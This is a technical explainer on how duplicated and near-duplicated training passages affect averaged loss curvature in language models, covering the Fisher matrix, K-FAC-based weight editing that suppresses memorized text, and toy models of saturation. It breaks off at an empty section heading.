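# Repeated training text and averaged loss curvature: where duplicated passages sit in a network's weights

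## Background: loss curvature, averaging and repeated text

Large language models memorize some of their training text. Given the opening of a passage, a model will sometimes continue it word for word, occasionally at great length. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, mentions that Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words. Where such text sits among a network's billions of weights matters for copyright, for privacy, and for understanding how much of a model's ability is recall.

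One recent line of work uses loss curvature, a measure of how sharply a model's error grows as its weights move away from their trained values, to find where memorized text is stored. Averaged over a lot of text, curvature is high for weight directions that many texts share and low for directions that serve a single memorized text, because one text is a tiny share of the data. This argument is fairly convincing for a passage that the model saw once, but most memorized passages occur in the training data many times, and its implications for them are much less obvious.

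### Curvature and the Fisher matrix

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its loss on a text is the average negative log-probability that it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers this loss in small steps: it computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves the weights a little way downhill. Late in training the average slope is close to zero in most directions, and what remains to describe is the shape of the valley. Write $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (the Hessian) and $v$ for a direction in weight space, of length one. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ along $v$ then changes the loss by roughly

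$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, v^\top H v .$$

The number $v^\top H v$ is the curvature of the loss along $v$. A small step along $v$ raises the loss a lot when this number is large, but the weights can move some way along $v$ with almost no increase in loss when it is near zero.

The Hessian is awkward to work with, partly because it can have negative curvature in some directions, so researchers often use a close relative, the Fisher matrix. For a single input $x$ it is

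$$F_x = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\right].$$

To compute the Fisher matrix $F$, we draw a next token $y$ from the model's own predictions, take the gradient of its log-probability, form the table of all pairwise products of the gradient's entries (the outer product), and average over draws. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains why this matrix measures curvature. If the weights move by a small vector $d$, the model's predictions shift by about $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top F d$ in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The Fisher matrix is also the Hessian that the loss would have if the next tokens came from the model's predictions instead of the training text, so it approximates the real Hessian, and the approximation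 should be good for a model that predicts its data well.

### What averaging does to a memorized example

Over a dataset of $N$ examples the Fisher matrix is an average:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} F_x , \qquad\text{so}\qquad v^\top F v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} v^\top F_x v .$$

Suppose only one of $N$ examples has a loss with curvature $c$ along the direction $v$, and the others have none. The average curvature along $v$ is then $c/N$. If every example has curvature $c$ along $v$, the average is $c$, however large the dataset.

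In a hypothetical set of a million examples, one memorized example has a curvature of 1,000 along its own private direction, and every example has a curvature of 0.1 along a shared direction. Averaged over the set, the curvature is 0.001 along the private direction and 0.1 along the shared one. The private direction is therefore ten thousand times sharper than the shared one for the memorized example, but a hundred times flatter in the average.

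This reversal is the core of the dilution argument in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025). Earlier research had tied memorization to high curvature. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024) found that the high-curvature samples in image datasets tended to be unusual, mislabeled or in conflict with other samples. They measured curvature with respect to the input, not the weights, but the same intuition applies because exact recall is brittle and a small disturbance breaks it. Merullo and colleagues accept this for individual examples but argue that the average is different. Mechanisms that many inputs share add up coherently and stay at high curvature, while the sharp directions of individual examples differ and "largely cancel in the average", leaving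 a low-curvature background.

"Cancel" is the wrong word, and for repeated text the difference matters. Along any direction $v$,

$$v^\top F_x v = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\left(v^\top \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right)^2\right] \ge 0 ,$$

because it is an average of squares. Mathematicians call such a matrix positive semidefinite, and *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* derives the property in one line from the outer product. Gradients can cancel, since one example may pull a weight up while another pulls it down. Their squares cannot. All that happens to an idiosyncratic direction is division by $N$. The total curvature of $F$, summed over all directions, still equals the average of the per-example totals, so the curvature of memorized examples survives in full, spread thinly over a great many directions.

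The correction does not change the conclusion about one-off examples. With the weights held fixed, every copy adds a zero or positive amount to the sum, so copies cannot offset each other.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, state the argument in the cleaner form: directions that encode particular samples are largely orthogonal to one another, and averaging suppresses them by a factor of about one over the size of the dataset. They also define a useful diagnostic, the participation ratio. If sample $i$ contributes curvature $c_i$ to a given direction, the ratio is

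$$\Psi = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i c_i^2} .$$

The participation ratio equals 1 when all $n$ samples contribute equally to a direction and $1/n$ when only one sample contributes. It distinguishes a direction to which many samples contribute a little from one to which a few contribute a lot, which curvature alone does not.

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) shows the same weighting by frequency in a simpler setting, a linear classifier in which some classes are far more common than others. Each class's block of the Hessian is weighted by the class's frequency, and over training the rarer classes have visibly smaller curvature. The result is about classes rather than passages of text, but it suggests that share of the data is what matters for curvature, with an example that appears only once as the extreme case.

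*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that the same number of copies of a text leaves a weaker memory in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. This effect is also called dilution, but corpus dilution affects what the model learns, whereas curvature dilution affects only an average computed after training. If a trained network's Fisher matrix is recomputed over five times as much text, with the memorized passage still in it once, the passage's share of the average falls to a fifth of what it was, but the network recites the passage exactly as well as before. Retraining on a corpus five times larger would change both the memory and the average, so an experiment that varies only corpus size cannot separate the two effects.

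### K-FAC and the curvature edit

Nobody can write down the full Fisher matrix of a large model. A single weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, and its Fisher matrix has 256 trillion entries. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced the approximation that most of this work relies on, K-FAC, as a way to speed up training. At each position in a text, a weight matrix $W$ receives a vector of activations $a$ from the layer below and, when the gradient flows backward, a vector $g$ at its output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is the outer product of $g$ and $a$. The exact Fisher matrix averages products that involve both vectors at once. K-FAC averages each vector's products separately and multiplies the results:

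$$F_W \approx G \otimes A , \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top], \quad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top] .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. In the example above, two matrices with 16 million entries each take the place of one with 256 trillion.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) had already applied EK-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC, to the MLP layers of language models, the feed-forward blocks that hold most of the weights. As in that paper, Merullo and colleagues sample the next tokens from the model's own predictions, as the definition of the Fisher matrix requires.

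K-FAC treats inputs and output gradients separately, so a component can score high even if its input direction is active on one set of texts and its output direction on another. This limits how well K-FAC can locate a particular text in the weights.

Merullo and colleagues use K-FAC to edit a model. The curvature edit works on one weight matrix at a time:

1. Run the model over a sample of its training data, about 20 million tokens in sequences of 512, and accumulate $A$ and $G$.
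2. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices. These are the directions that a matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. Call the eigenvectors of $G$ $u_i$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and those of $A$ $v_j$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$.
3. Pair every $u_i$ with every $v_j$. Each pair defines a component $u_i v_j^\top$ of the same shape as $W$, and its score $\lambda_i \mu_j$ is the K-FAC estimate of curvature along it.
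4. Express $W$ as a weighted sum of these components, with coefficients $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$.
5. Go down the list from the highest score and keep components until their scores add up to 60% of the total. Set all other coefficients to zero and put the matrix back together.

Suppose $G$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and $A$ has eigenvalues 2 and 1. The four scores are then 6, 3, 2 and 1, which total 12, and the target is 7.2. The first component falls short of the target, but the first two reach 9, so the edit keeps those two and deletes the others. The threshold applies to curvature, not to the number of components. The selection also ignores the size of the coefficient $C_{ij}$, so the edit deletes a component with a low score even if it contributes a lot to $W$.

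The main experiment applies the edit to two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. The edit cuts exact recitation of memorized web text from 99.9% to 3.4%.

When step 1 draws a random sample of 20 million tokens from a corpus of 100 billion, a passage that occurs once in the corpus has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being included. It therefore usually contributes nothing to the estimate, and its components score low because little else uses them. A passage with 10,000 copies will appear about twice. Texts with many copies are the interesting cases whether the estimate uses a sample or the full corpus.

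### Kinds of repeated text

"Repeated" covers several things that may behave differently.

Even for exact duplicates, which are identical strings of tokens, the count depends on the matching rule. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counts identical windows of 32 tokens. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) counts a training example as a repeat if it shares a run of 30 or more tokens with the target. Both rules detect a repeated passage inside an otherwise different document, which comparing whole documents would miss.

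Near-duplicates share most of their wording but differ in details such as a name, a date or the formatting. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) measures this difference with a distance between sequences, such as the number of token edits that turn one into the other. It counts any sequence within a chosen tolerance of a training sequence as part of the training data, on the grounds that the model has in effect seen its content. This is a sensible way to decide what a model has seen, but it is less informative about curvature. Two copies of a contract that differ only in the client's name train the model toward the same predictions almost everywhere except at the name, where their gradients may point in different directions.

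Web boilerplate is the text that sites produce by template, such as cookie notices, comment rules and navigation menus. It includes both exact and near-duplicates, often in very large numbers. According to Prashanth and colleagues, the highly duplicated prose that models reproduce is largely webpage boilerplate, liturgy, and software licenses or other legal text, while the highly duplicated code is mostly standard web-page markup and scripts. The memorized passages that Merullo and colleagues print as random samples are similar: a "save for later" widget, a list of HTML tags with their definitions, a Spanish conjugation page and verses from the Gospel of Matthew. They removed memorized sequences with nearly identical endings from their test set so that a few templates would not dominate it, but the copies remain in the training data.

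Famous quotations also have fixed wording, but they appear in many contexts, from school essays to calendars. Merullo and colleagues test them separately, using 512 historical quotations for which the model must supply the last eight tokens.

A rare fact, such as the name of a small company's chief executive, may appear in the training text a handful of times, each time in different words. A count of matching token windows would then find nothing. Merullo and colleagues place facts between memorization and general ability because a fact is a specific piece of information, but the model can usually produce it in wordings it never saw. A fact therefore has a frequency but no copy count in the strict sense, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

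### Why repetition is the hard case

Evidence suggests that memorized text is mostly text the model saw more than once, so the dilution argument needs further work. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) grouped training sequences by copy count, from 2 to 900, with 1,000 sequences per group, and measured the fraction of each group that a model reproduced. The fraction rose roughly with the logarithm of the copy count. Models seldom reproduced strings with only a few copies, though it did happen.

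Prashanth and colleagues start from memorized sequences and measure how common each one is. They use the Pythia models, which are open models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, a large public corpus. A sequence counts as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. Sequences with at least six duplicates, which they call recitation, make up the majority of memorized data at every model size and throughout training, despite the earlier attempt to remove duplicates. Sequences that are neither highly duplicated nor built on a simple repeating or counting pattern make up 4.49% of memorized data in the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 11.34% in the largest (12 billion).

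Duan and colleagues also find that most memorized content consists of repeated sequences, but that many complex sequences that occur only once persist in the weights too. Memorization of these one-off sequences is apparently more common in larger models.

This argument doesn't account for repeated text. A software license with 10,000 copies enters the sum 10,000 times, so the factor $1/N$ no longer describes its share. The copies' contributions may add up and move the license's directions toward the high-curvature part of the spectrum, which serves general ability. Or each copy may contribute almost nothing, because the model already predicts the text almost perfectly. The number of copies may also matter less than how closely the license resembles ordinary prose, because the model could process prose-like text using directions that millions of other texts already keep at high curvature.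 Nobody appears to have published a plot of a text's place in the curvature spectrum against its number of copies, so the evidence for choosing between these possibilities is indirect.

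## First view: copies add up, so repetition raises curvature

The simplest answer takes the average at face value: a text's weight directions should climb the curvature spectrum in proportion to its copy count.

Merullo et al. and Bernstein et al. both tie high average curvature to directions that many inputs share. This view extends their argument to duplicates, since neither account requires the inputs to differ and identical inputs share all their directions. Neither group draws this conclusion, and no author appears to have defended it. It is still the natural place to start, because it follows from the definition of an average and needs few assumptions about how networks learn.

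### The copy-count formula

Suppose that $m$ of the $N$ examples are identical copies of one text. Each copy has curvature $k$ along a direction $v$, and no other example has any curvature there. Then

$$v^\top F v = \frac{mk}{N} .$$

If $N$ = 1,000,000 and $k$ = 100, a single copy gives an average curvature of 0.0001. A shared direction that 1% of all examples use, with a curvature of 1 for each of them, has an average curvature of 0.01. The repeated text reaches that average at 100 copies and ten times that at 1,000 copies.

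More generally, if a fraction $f$ of examples use the shared direction and each has curvature $c$ along it, the text overtakes it when

$$\frac{m}{N} > \frac{f c}{k} .$$

The effect therefore depends on the text's share of the data. The break-even share in this example is one in 10,000, so a dataset ten times larger would require 1,000 copies instead of 100.

This makes the copy counts in real corpora less impressive than they sound. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found more than 700,000 sequences with at least 1,000 copies each in SlimPajama, a web corpus of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. But 627 billion tokens make about 6.3 billion passages of 100 tokens, so a passage would need roughly 630,000 copies to reach a share of one in 10,000. A passage with 1,000 copies would contribute as much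 only if its curvature per copy were about 63,000 instead of 100. The view's practical importance depends heavily on the right value of $k$ for real passages, which is an open question.

K-FAC further increases the number of copies needed. Suppose a text makes up a share $s$ of the data, and no other text uses its input direction or its output-gradient direction. Its true average curvature is proportional to $s$, but its K-FAC score is proportional to $s^2$ because K-FAC averages inputs and output gradients separately. If the shared direction's inputs and output gradients are active on only 1% of the data, its score falls to 0.01² = 0.0001. To match it, the text now needs a share of one in 1,000, or 1,000 copies instead of 100. Real passages overlap with other text in their inputs, so the actual penalty is probably smaller. Still, the spectrum that Merullo and colleagues compute should place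 moderately repeated text lower than an exact Fisher matrix would.

The formula also assumes that $k$ stays the same however many copies the model trained on, which is exactly what the second view denies.

### Class frequency: an earlier version of the formula

Research on optimizers had already produced something close to this formula. In the linear model of *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, if the classifier gives the right answer probability $p$ on examples of class $j$, the Hessian block for that class's weights is approximately

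$$p(1-p)\,\pi_j\,\bar{H}_j ,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the class's share of the data and $\bar{H}_j$ is the average outer product of the inputs in that class. The factor $\pi_j$ appears only during training. At the start, when the classifier gives every class the same probability, every example contributes equally to every block and the blocks are all the same. Once the classifier begins to assign examples to their classes, each example adds curvature mostly to the weights of its own class, and common classes pull ahead.

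The same paper uses a simplified dataset, in which all examples of a class are exact duplicates, to prove a result about how fast different optimizers learn. With inputs of length one, the curvature for a class with $m$ examples is about $p(1-p)\,m/N$, which is the copy-count formula with $k = p(1-p)$. So the formula holds in at least one model that can be worked out by hand, although $k$ shrinks there as the classifier becomes certain.

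A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025), studies a model trained with a squared loss to predict each word from the previous one. The curvature of a squared loss doesn't depend on how well the model fits, so the factor $p(1-p)$ drops out, and the curvature along a word's own input direction is the word's frequency. The frequencies follow a power law, as they roughly do in real text. Under Zipf's law, the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The curvature spectrum then has a few high values and a long tail of low ones, but most samples still come from the rare words in that tail.

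*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) keeps the power law and also assumes that every word has the same collision probability, which is the chance that two random occurrences of a word have the same word after them. The next word is then exactly as predictable after a frequent word as after a rare one, and words differ only in frequency. This may be reasonable for single words, since a word that occurs 10,000 times also occurs in thousands of different contexts. But it fails for duplicated passages such as a license, because 10,000 copies repeat one context, and more copies usually make the next word more predictable.

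### Near-duplicates and facts

Near-duplicates need a more general formula. Suppose that $m$ texts each contribute one gradient $g_i$ of squared length $k$, and that any two of these gradients have overlap $r$, meaning the cosine of the angle between them. Exact copies have $r = 1$ and unrelated texts have $r$ near 0. Together the texts contribute

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i g_i^\top$$

to the Fisher matrix. The nonzero eigenvalues of this sum are the same as those of the $m \times m$ table of inner products between the gradients, divided by $N$. The table has $k$ on its diagonal and $rk$ everywhere else. Such a table has one large eigenvalue, for the sum of all the gradients, and $m-1$ equal small ones, for the differences between them:

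$$\lambda_{\text{shared}} = \frac{k\,(1+(m-1)r)}{N}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{distinguishing}} = \frac{k\,(1-r)}{N} .$$

The $m$ eigenvalues sum to $mk/N$ for any $r$. The overlap only determines how the curvature is split between what the texts share and what distinguishes them.

For 100 contracts that follow one template and differ in names and dates, with $r$ = 0.9, the template's direction has an average curvature of 0.00901, about 90% of what 100 exact copies would reach. Each distinguishing direction has a curvature of 0.00001, which is about 900 times lower and also below the 0.0001 of a passage that occurs once. Adding more contracts raises the template's curvature but not that of the names and dates, because $m$ does not appear in the second formula. If this is right, an edit that deletes low-curvature directions could remove the names and dates but keep the template. That would help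 privacy, since the names and dates are usually the sensitive part.

The overlap $r$ depends on the gradients that two texts produce, so it can differ from the fraction of words they share. Tokens that are harder to predict produce larger gradients, and names are harder to predict than legal boilerplate, so two contracts that share 95% of their words but contain different names may have an overlap well below 0.95. Even exact copies can have an overlap below 1 if they sit in different documents, because the preceding text changes the activations.

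The same formula applies to facts. Suppose 20 sentences name the chief executive of a small company, each in different words. At the position where the model predicts the name, the gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product of an output gradient and an input activation. The overlap between two sentences' gradients is therefore the overlap of their output gradients multiplied by the overlap of their input activations. The output gradients should be fairly similar because the target is the same name, while the input activations vary with the wording. If the two overlaps are 0.6 and 0.5, then $r$ = 0.3.

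The shared direction of the fact then has an average curvature of 0.00067, whereas 20 exact copies of one sentence would give 0.002. A fact stated in varied wording still accumulates curvature, but in this example at roughly a third of the rate of exact repetition. The fact would have to be stated 331 times to match 100 exact copies. Common facts should therefore sit higher in the spectrum than rare ones, which should stay near the bottom.

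| Texts ($N$ = 1,000,000, $k$ = 100) | Overlap $r$ | Shared direction | Each distinguishing direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One passage, one copy | – | 0.0001 | – |
| 100 exact copies | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 100 near-duplicates | 0.9 | 0.00901 | 0.00001 |
| 20 exact copies | 1 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 20 statements of one fact | 0.3 | 0.00067 | 0.00007 |

### Fuzzy duplicates: a measurement to compare with the formula

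The values of $r$ above are guesses. Shilov and colleagues measured something close to $r$, although they were studying memorization, not curvature. They generated artificial 100-token passages with Llama-2 7B, inserted them into public-domain books and continued training several small language models on those books for one pass. In the control runs, they inserted between one and ten exact copies of each passage. In the other runs, they inserted one exact copy and nine fuzzy duplicates, with some tokens replaced, removed or reordered.

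They then tested how well the model's output probabilities distinguish the inserted passages from comparable ones that they had left out. From the control runs they read off $\nu$, the number of exact copies that would give the same score as the fuzzy set, and defined the exact duplicate equivalent

$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{n - 1} ,$$

where $n$ = 10 is the number of versions including the original. Solving for $\nu$ gives $1+(n-1)\rho$, which has the same form as the factor $1+(m-1)r$ in the overlap formula.

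The match in form is partly built in, since dividing by $n-1$ makes $\nu$ look linear in the number of versions. The fuzzy sets always had ten versions, so the experiment does not show whether $\rho$ would stay constant for a hundred or a thousand. Still, there is a reason to expect $\rho$ and $r$ to be close. A small training step on one text changes the loss on another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients, so a near-duplicate with overlap $r$ should reduce the loss on the original $r$ times as much as an exact copy does. This argument holds only to first order, and it concerns gradients on the actual text during training, while the Fisher matrix uses predictions sampled from the finished model. So $\rho$ is a rough guide to $r$ and could be off by a fair amount.

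For GPT-Neo 1.3B, $\rho$ is about 0.80 when 5 of the 100 tokens differ, 0.65 for 10, 0.45 for 20 and 0.19 for 50. At 10 replaced tokens, the four main models all fall between 0.60 and 0.65, although 0.9 of the tokens are unchanged. Each replacement therefore lowers $\rho$ about as much as if three or four tokens had been lost, presumably because a changed token also alters the context for the tokens that follow it. Consistent with this, cutting tokens from the beginning or end of a passage lowers $\rho$ less than removing the same number from scattered positions.

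Using 0.65 instead of 0.9 in the contract example lowers the template's curvature from 0.00901 to about 0.0065 and raises the curvature of each distinguishing direction from 0.00001 to 0.000035. The separation is weaker but still present, with the template's curvature nearly 190 times that of each distinguishing direction instead of 900 times.

For facts the numbers are less favorable. Shilov and colleagues had three language models paraphrase the passages and found $\rho$ between 0.13 and 0.34, with higher values when the paraphrases kept more of the original phrases. The guess of 0.3 is near the top of this range. For the 20 statements of a fact, the range gives an average curvature between 0.00035 and 0.00075. Meaning mattered surprisingly little. With 10 tokens replaced, $\rho$ was 0.65 for plausible substitutes and 0.54 for random ones. But the test measures memory for a particular wording,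 and a model could learn a fact from paraphrases without learning any one sentence. Shilov and colleagues also caution that larger models, or models trained from scratch, might rely more on meaning.

Near-duplicates are common enough to affect the count of a passage's copies. The team took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each in SlimPajama, searched 5% of the corpus for altered versions, and scaled up the counts. On average, a sequence had about 4,000 further versions within 14 token edits and more than 25,000 within 50. The team's experiments suggest a $\rho$ of at least 0.6 for versions within 14 edits and at least 0.2 for those within 50. Wikipedia's articles on French communes are one source of near-duplicates, since they repeat a template and change the name and a few attributes.

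Counting each version at the low end of its range gives 1,000 + 2,400 + 4,000, or roughly 7,400 effective copies. Counting only exact copies would understate the repetition by a factor of seven. But 7,400 is still only about 1/85 of the 630,000 copies that the earlier example would require in a corpus of this size. Under the first view, therefore, ordinary boilerplate could rival a direction that 1% of all text uses only if $k$ were much larger or the repetition much heavier.

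### When a repeated text gets a direction of its own

The formula $mk/N$ gives the curvature along the text's own direction, but the eigenvectors in the curvature spectrum need not point in that direction. If thousands of one-off texts have similar curvature, the eigenvectors are mixtures of all their directions, and a moderately repeated text may be spread over many of these mixtures.

Bernstein and colleagues give a condition for escaping such a mixture in an appendix on a simple linear model. The model has a few informative features and $d$ noise features, each with a true variance of 1. Write $n$ for the number of samples minus the number of informative features. In a finite sample the estimated variances of the noise do not all equal 1. They spread out into a continuous band, the bulk, whose upper edge is at

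$$\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 ,$$

and an informative feature separates from the bulk only if its true variance exceeds

$$1+\sqrt{d/n} .$$

Below this threshold, its estimated eigenvector mixes with the noise, so deleting low eigenvalues removes useful information as well as noise. The condition comes from a 2005 result by Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates the threshold with 500 features and 1,000 samples, which put it at about 1.71. In the textbook's simulations, a direction with variance 2.5 produces an eigenvalue clearly outside the bulk, but when the variance is 1.5, the histogram looks like pure noise.

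This threshold does not apply to copies as it stands. It assumes independent samples that all carry some of the same signal, whereas copies are one sample with extra weight. *Spiked separable covariance matrices and principal components* (2019) covers a more general case, in which individual samples as well as features can stand out. For otherwise pure noise, samples and features simply trade places in the formula, so a text with $m$ copies separates when

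$$m > 1+\sqrt{n/d} .$$

A general condition in *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) leads to the same result. Adding a term of strength $\alpha$ along a direction unrelated to the rest of the matrix produces a separate eigenvalue $\lambda$ if some $\lambda$ above the bulk satisfies

$$s(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\alpha} ,$$

where $s(\lambda)$ is the average of $1/(\lambda-\lambda_i)$ over the bulk eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Here $\alpha$ is the text's contribution $mk/N$. For unit-variance noise, $k$ is about $d$ and the condition reduces to the inequality above.

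With 500 features and 1,000 samples, three copies are enough to separate a text from the bulk of one-off texts. With 16 million weights and a million texts, two are enough. When there are many more weights than texts, the gradients of unrelated texts barely overlap, so each one-off text has an eigenvalue near $k/N$ and a text with two copies has one near $2k/N$. The duplicated text's eigenvalue is still far below those of the shared directions.

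Real networks also don't match the assumptions. Texts that appear only once differ widely in curvature, and directions shared by few or many texts probably fill the range above them, so there may be no clean edge to cross. The distinction between having curvature and having an eigenvector still applies. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* adds that, depending on how the spectrum thins out at its edge, the new eigenvector's alignment with the added direction either grows gradually from zero or jumps at once to a substantial value. If such a jump occurs in language models, a few more copies could move a passage from being spread across many components to dominating one.

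### High curvature without generalization

Suppose the first view is correct and a random string of characters occurs 10,000 times among the million examples. With $k$ = 100, its average curvature would be 1, a hundred times that of the shared direction in the earlier example. Knowing the string doesn't help the model predict anything else, so it is pure memorization. But it would be at the top of the spectrum, so the curvature edit would keep it.

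High curvature would then show that many examples depend on a direction, but not whether those examples are varied or identical, so it would no longer be a mark of generalization. The participation ratio can't distinguish the two cases, because it counts each copy as a separate sample. It is 0.01 both for the string and for the direction that 1% of varied text uses. Low curvature is ambiguous too. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that some low-curvature directions may hold precise and sophisticated structure that few inputs need.

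The obvious remedy is to remove duplicates from the data over which the curvature is averaged. If only one copy of the string remains, its average curvature drops from 1 to about 0.0001, while the shared direction stays at about 0.01. The weights have not changed, so the string's place in the spectrum depends on which data the researcher chooses to average over after training. Bernstein and colleagues observed a similar dependence on the choice of data in image classifiers with mislabeled examples.

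Deduplication is an incomplete remedy because it can leave near-duplicates behind. Shilov and colleagues estimated that a common rule, which removes any exact overlap of 50 tokens, would leave on average about 2,500 altered versions of each heavily repeated SlimPajama sequence they studied, all within 20 token edits of it. With a $\rho$ of at least 0.3 at that distance, these versions would together still count as much as about 750 exact copies.

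## Second view: well-learned text stops adding curvature

The copy-count formula treats $k$, the curvature that each copy contributes, as a constant. But repetition makes a model's predictions of a text more confident, and under the standard loss, confident predictions contribute little curvature. The second view treats this as the main effect. Each extra copy increases the text's share of the average but reduces the curvature that every copy contributes. For a text the model has memorized, the two effects might nearly cancel.

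### Why confident predictions are flat

Take a prediction with only two possible next tokens. Let $z$ be the margin, here the score of the correct token minus the score of its rival, so that the model gives the correct token the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, and its second derivative with respect to the margin is

$$p\,(1-p) .$$

This factor is 0.25 when the two tokens are equally likely, 0.09 at $p$ = 0.9, about 0.01 at $p$ = 0.99 and about 0.001 at $p$ = 0.999.

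The Fisher matrix averages squared gradients over next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, and this gives the same factor, $p(1-p)$. At $p$ = 0.99, 99 draws in 100 return the favored token, with a squared gradient of $(1-p)^2$ = 0.0001. The remaining draw returns the rival, with a squared gradient of $p^2$, or about 0.98. The average is 0.0099, which equals $p(1-p)$, and 99% of it comes from the rare draw.

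For a full vocabulary, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, write the curvature of a single example as approximately

$$J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{p}) - \mathbf{p}\mathbf{p}^\top\right) J ,$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ lists the probabilities of all the tokens and $J$ records how strongly each token's score responds to each weight. When one probability approaches 1, every entry of the middle matrix approaches 0. $J$ need not shrink at all, so a text can have almost no curvature while its scores still depend strongly on the weights. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) derives an exact formula for the total curvature of a convolutional layer. It contains the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the classes, which starts close to 1 in a model with many classes and falls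 as the predictions become confident.

### A one-weight model of repetition

A toy model gives a rough idea of how quickly this saturation sets in. It is an original derivation, not a published result. Suppose that a single weight $w$ serves only one text, which has $m$ copies among $N$ examples. Each copy poses one two-way prediction with margin $w$, and training minimizes

$$\frac{m}{N}\log(1+e^{-w}) + \frac{c}{2}w^2 .$$

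The second term is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. At the minimum the two forces balance, so $\frac{m}{N}(1-p) = cw$, where $p$ is the sigmoid of $w$. The text's averaged curvature is $\frac{m}{N}p(1-p)$, and substituting the balance condition turns this into

$$c\,w\,p .$$

The table below gives the results for $N$ = 1,000,000 and $c$ = 0.0001. The last column keeps the curvature per copy at its initial 0.25, as in the first view.

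| Copies $m$ | Weight $w$ | Probability $p$ | Curvature per copy | Averaged curvature | First view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.25 | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.000024 | 0.000025 |
| 10,000 | 3.36 | 0.966 | 0.032 | 0.00032 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.23 | 0.9993 | 0.00072 | 0.00072 | 0.25 |

The copy-count formula holds almost exactly up to about 100 copies. Going from 100 to 10,000 copies multiplies the averaged curvature by only 13, and going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 roughly doubles it. For large $m$, the curvature grows approximately with the logarithm of the copy count.

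The bend comes near $m = Nc$, which is 100 copies here. If $c$ is a hundred times smaller, saturation begins with the first copy, and a text with 10,000 copies has an averaged curvature of 0.0000072 instead of 0.00032. Weaker weight decay therefore means lower curvature. It allows larger weights, which let the model be very confident, and the loss is flatter when the model is confident. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) reports the same pattern in real classifiers. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, the largest curvature rose from 12.3 without weight decay to 15.8 at the strongest setting, while accuracy on held-out images improved slightly.

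The toy model also predicts that stronger weight decay widens the curvature gap between frequent and rare text. With the stronger decay, the averaged curvature at 10,000 copies is about 1,300 times that at a single copy, but with the weaker decay it is only 30 times. Merullo and colleagues observed something similar in image models, where higher weight decay typically made high- and low-curvature directions differ more in their response to memorized and ordinary images. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because weight decay also changes which mechanisms a network learns.

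The model makes the strong assumptions that training runs to the minimum, no other text affects the weight, and the margin always responds to the weight at the same rate. The choice of optimizer also matters, as a theorem in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* implies. The theorem covers the paper's simplified dataset of exact duplicates, without weight decay. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss of a class with frequency $\pi$ falls in proportion to $1/(\pi t)$ after training time $t$. When the loss is small, it is about $1-p$, so the averaged curvature $\pi p(1-p)$ is roughly proportional to $1/t$. Frequency cancels out, which is a stronger form of saturation than in the one-weight model.

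The theorem gives the opposite result for sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount regardless of the gradient's size. The loss then falls at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency, so all classes reach the same $p$ and curvature is again proportional to the number of copies. The paper uses sign descent as a stand-in for Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. It also found that rarer classes have smaller curvature in a linear model trained with Adam. This is a problem for the second view because its central prediction may depend on an optimizer that language models don't use.

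### Measurements in trained networks

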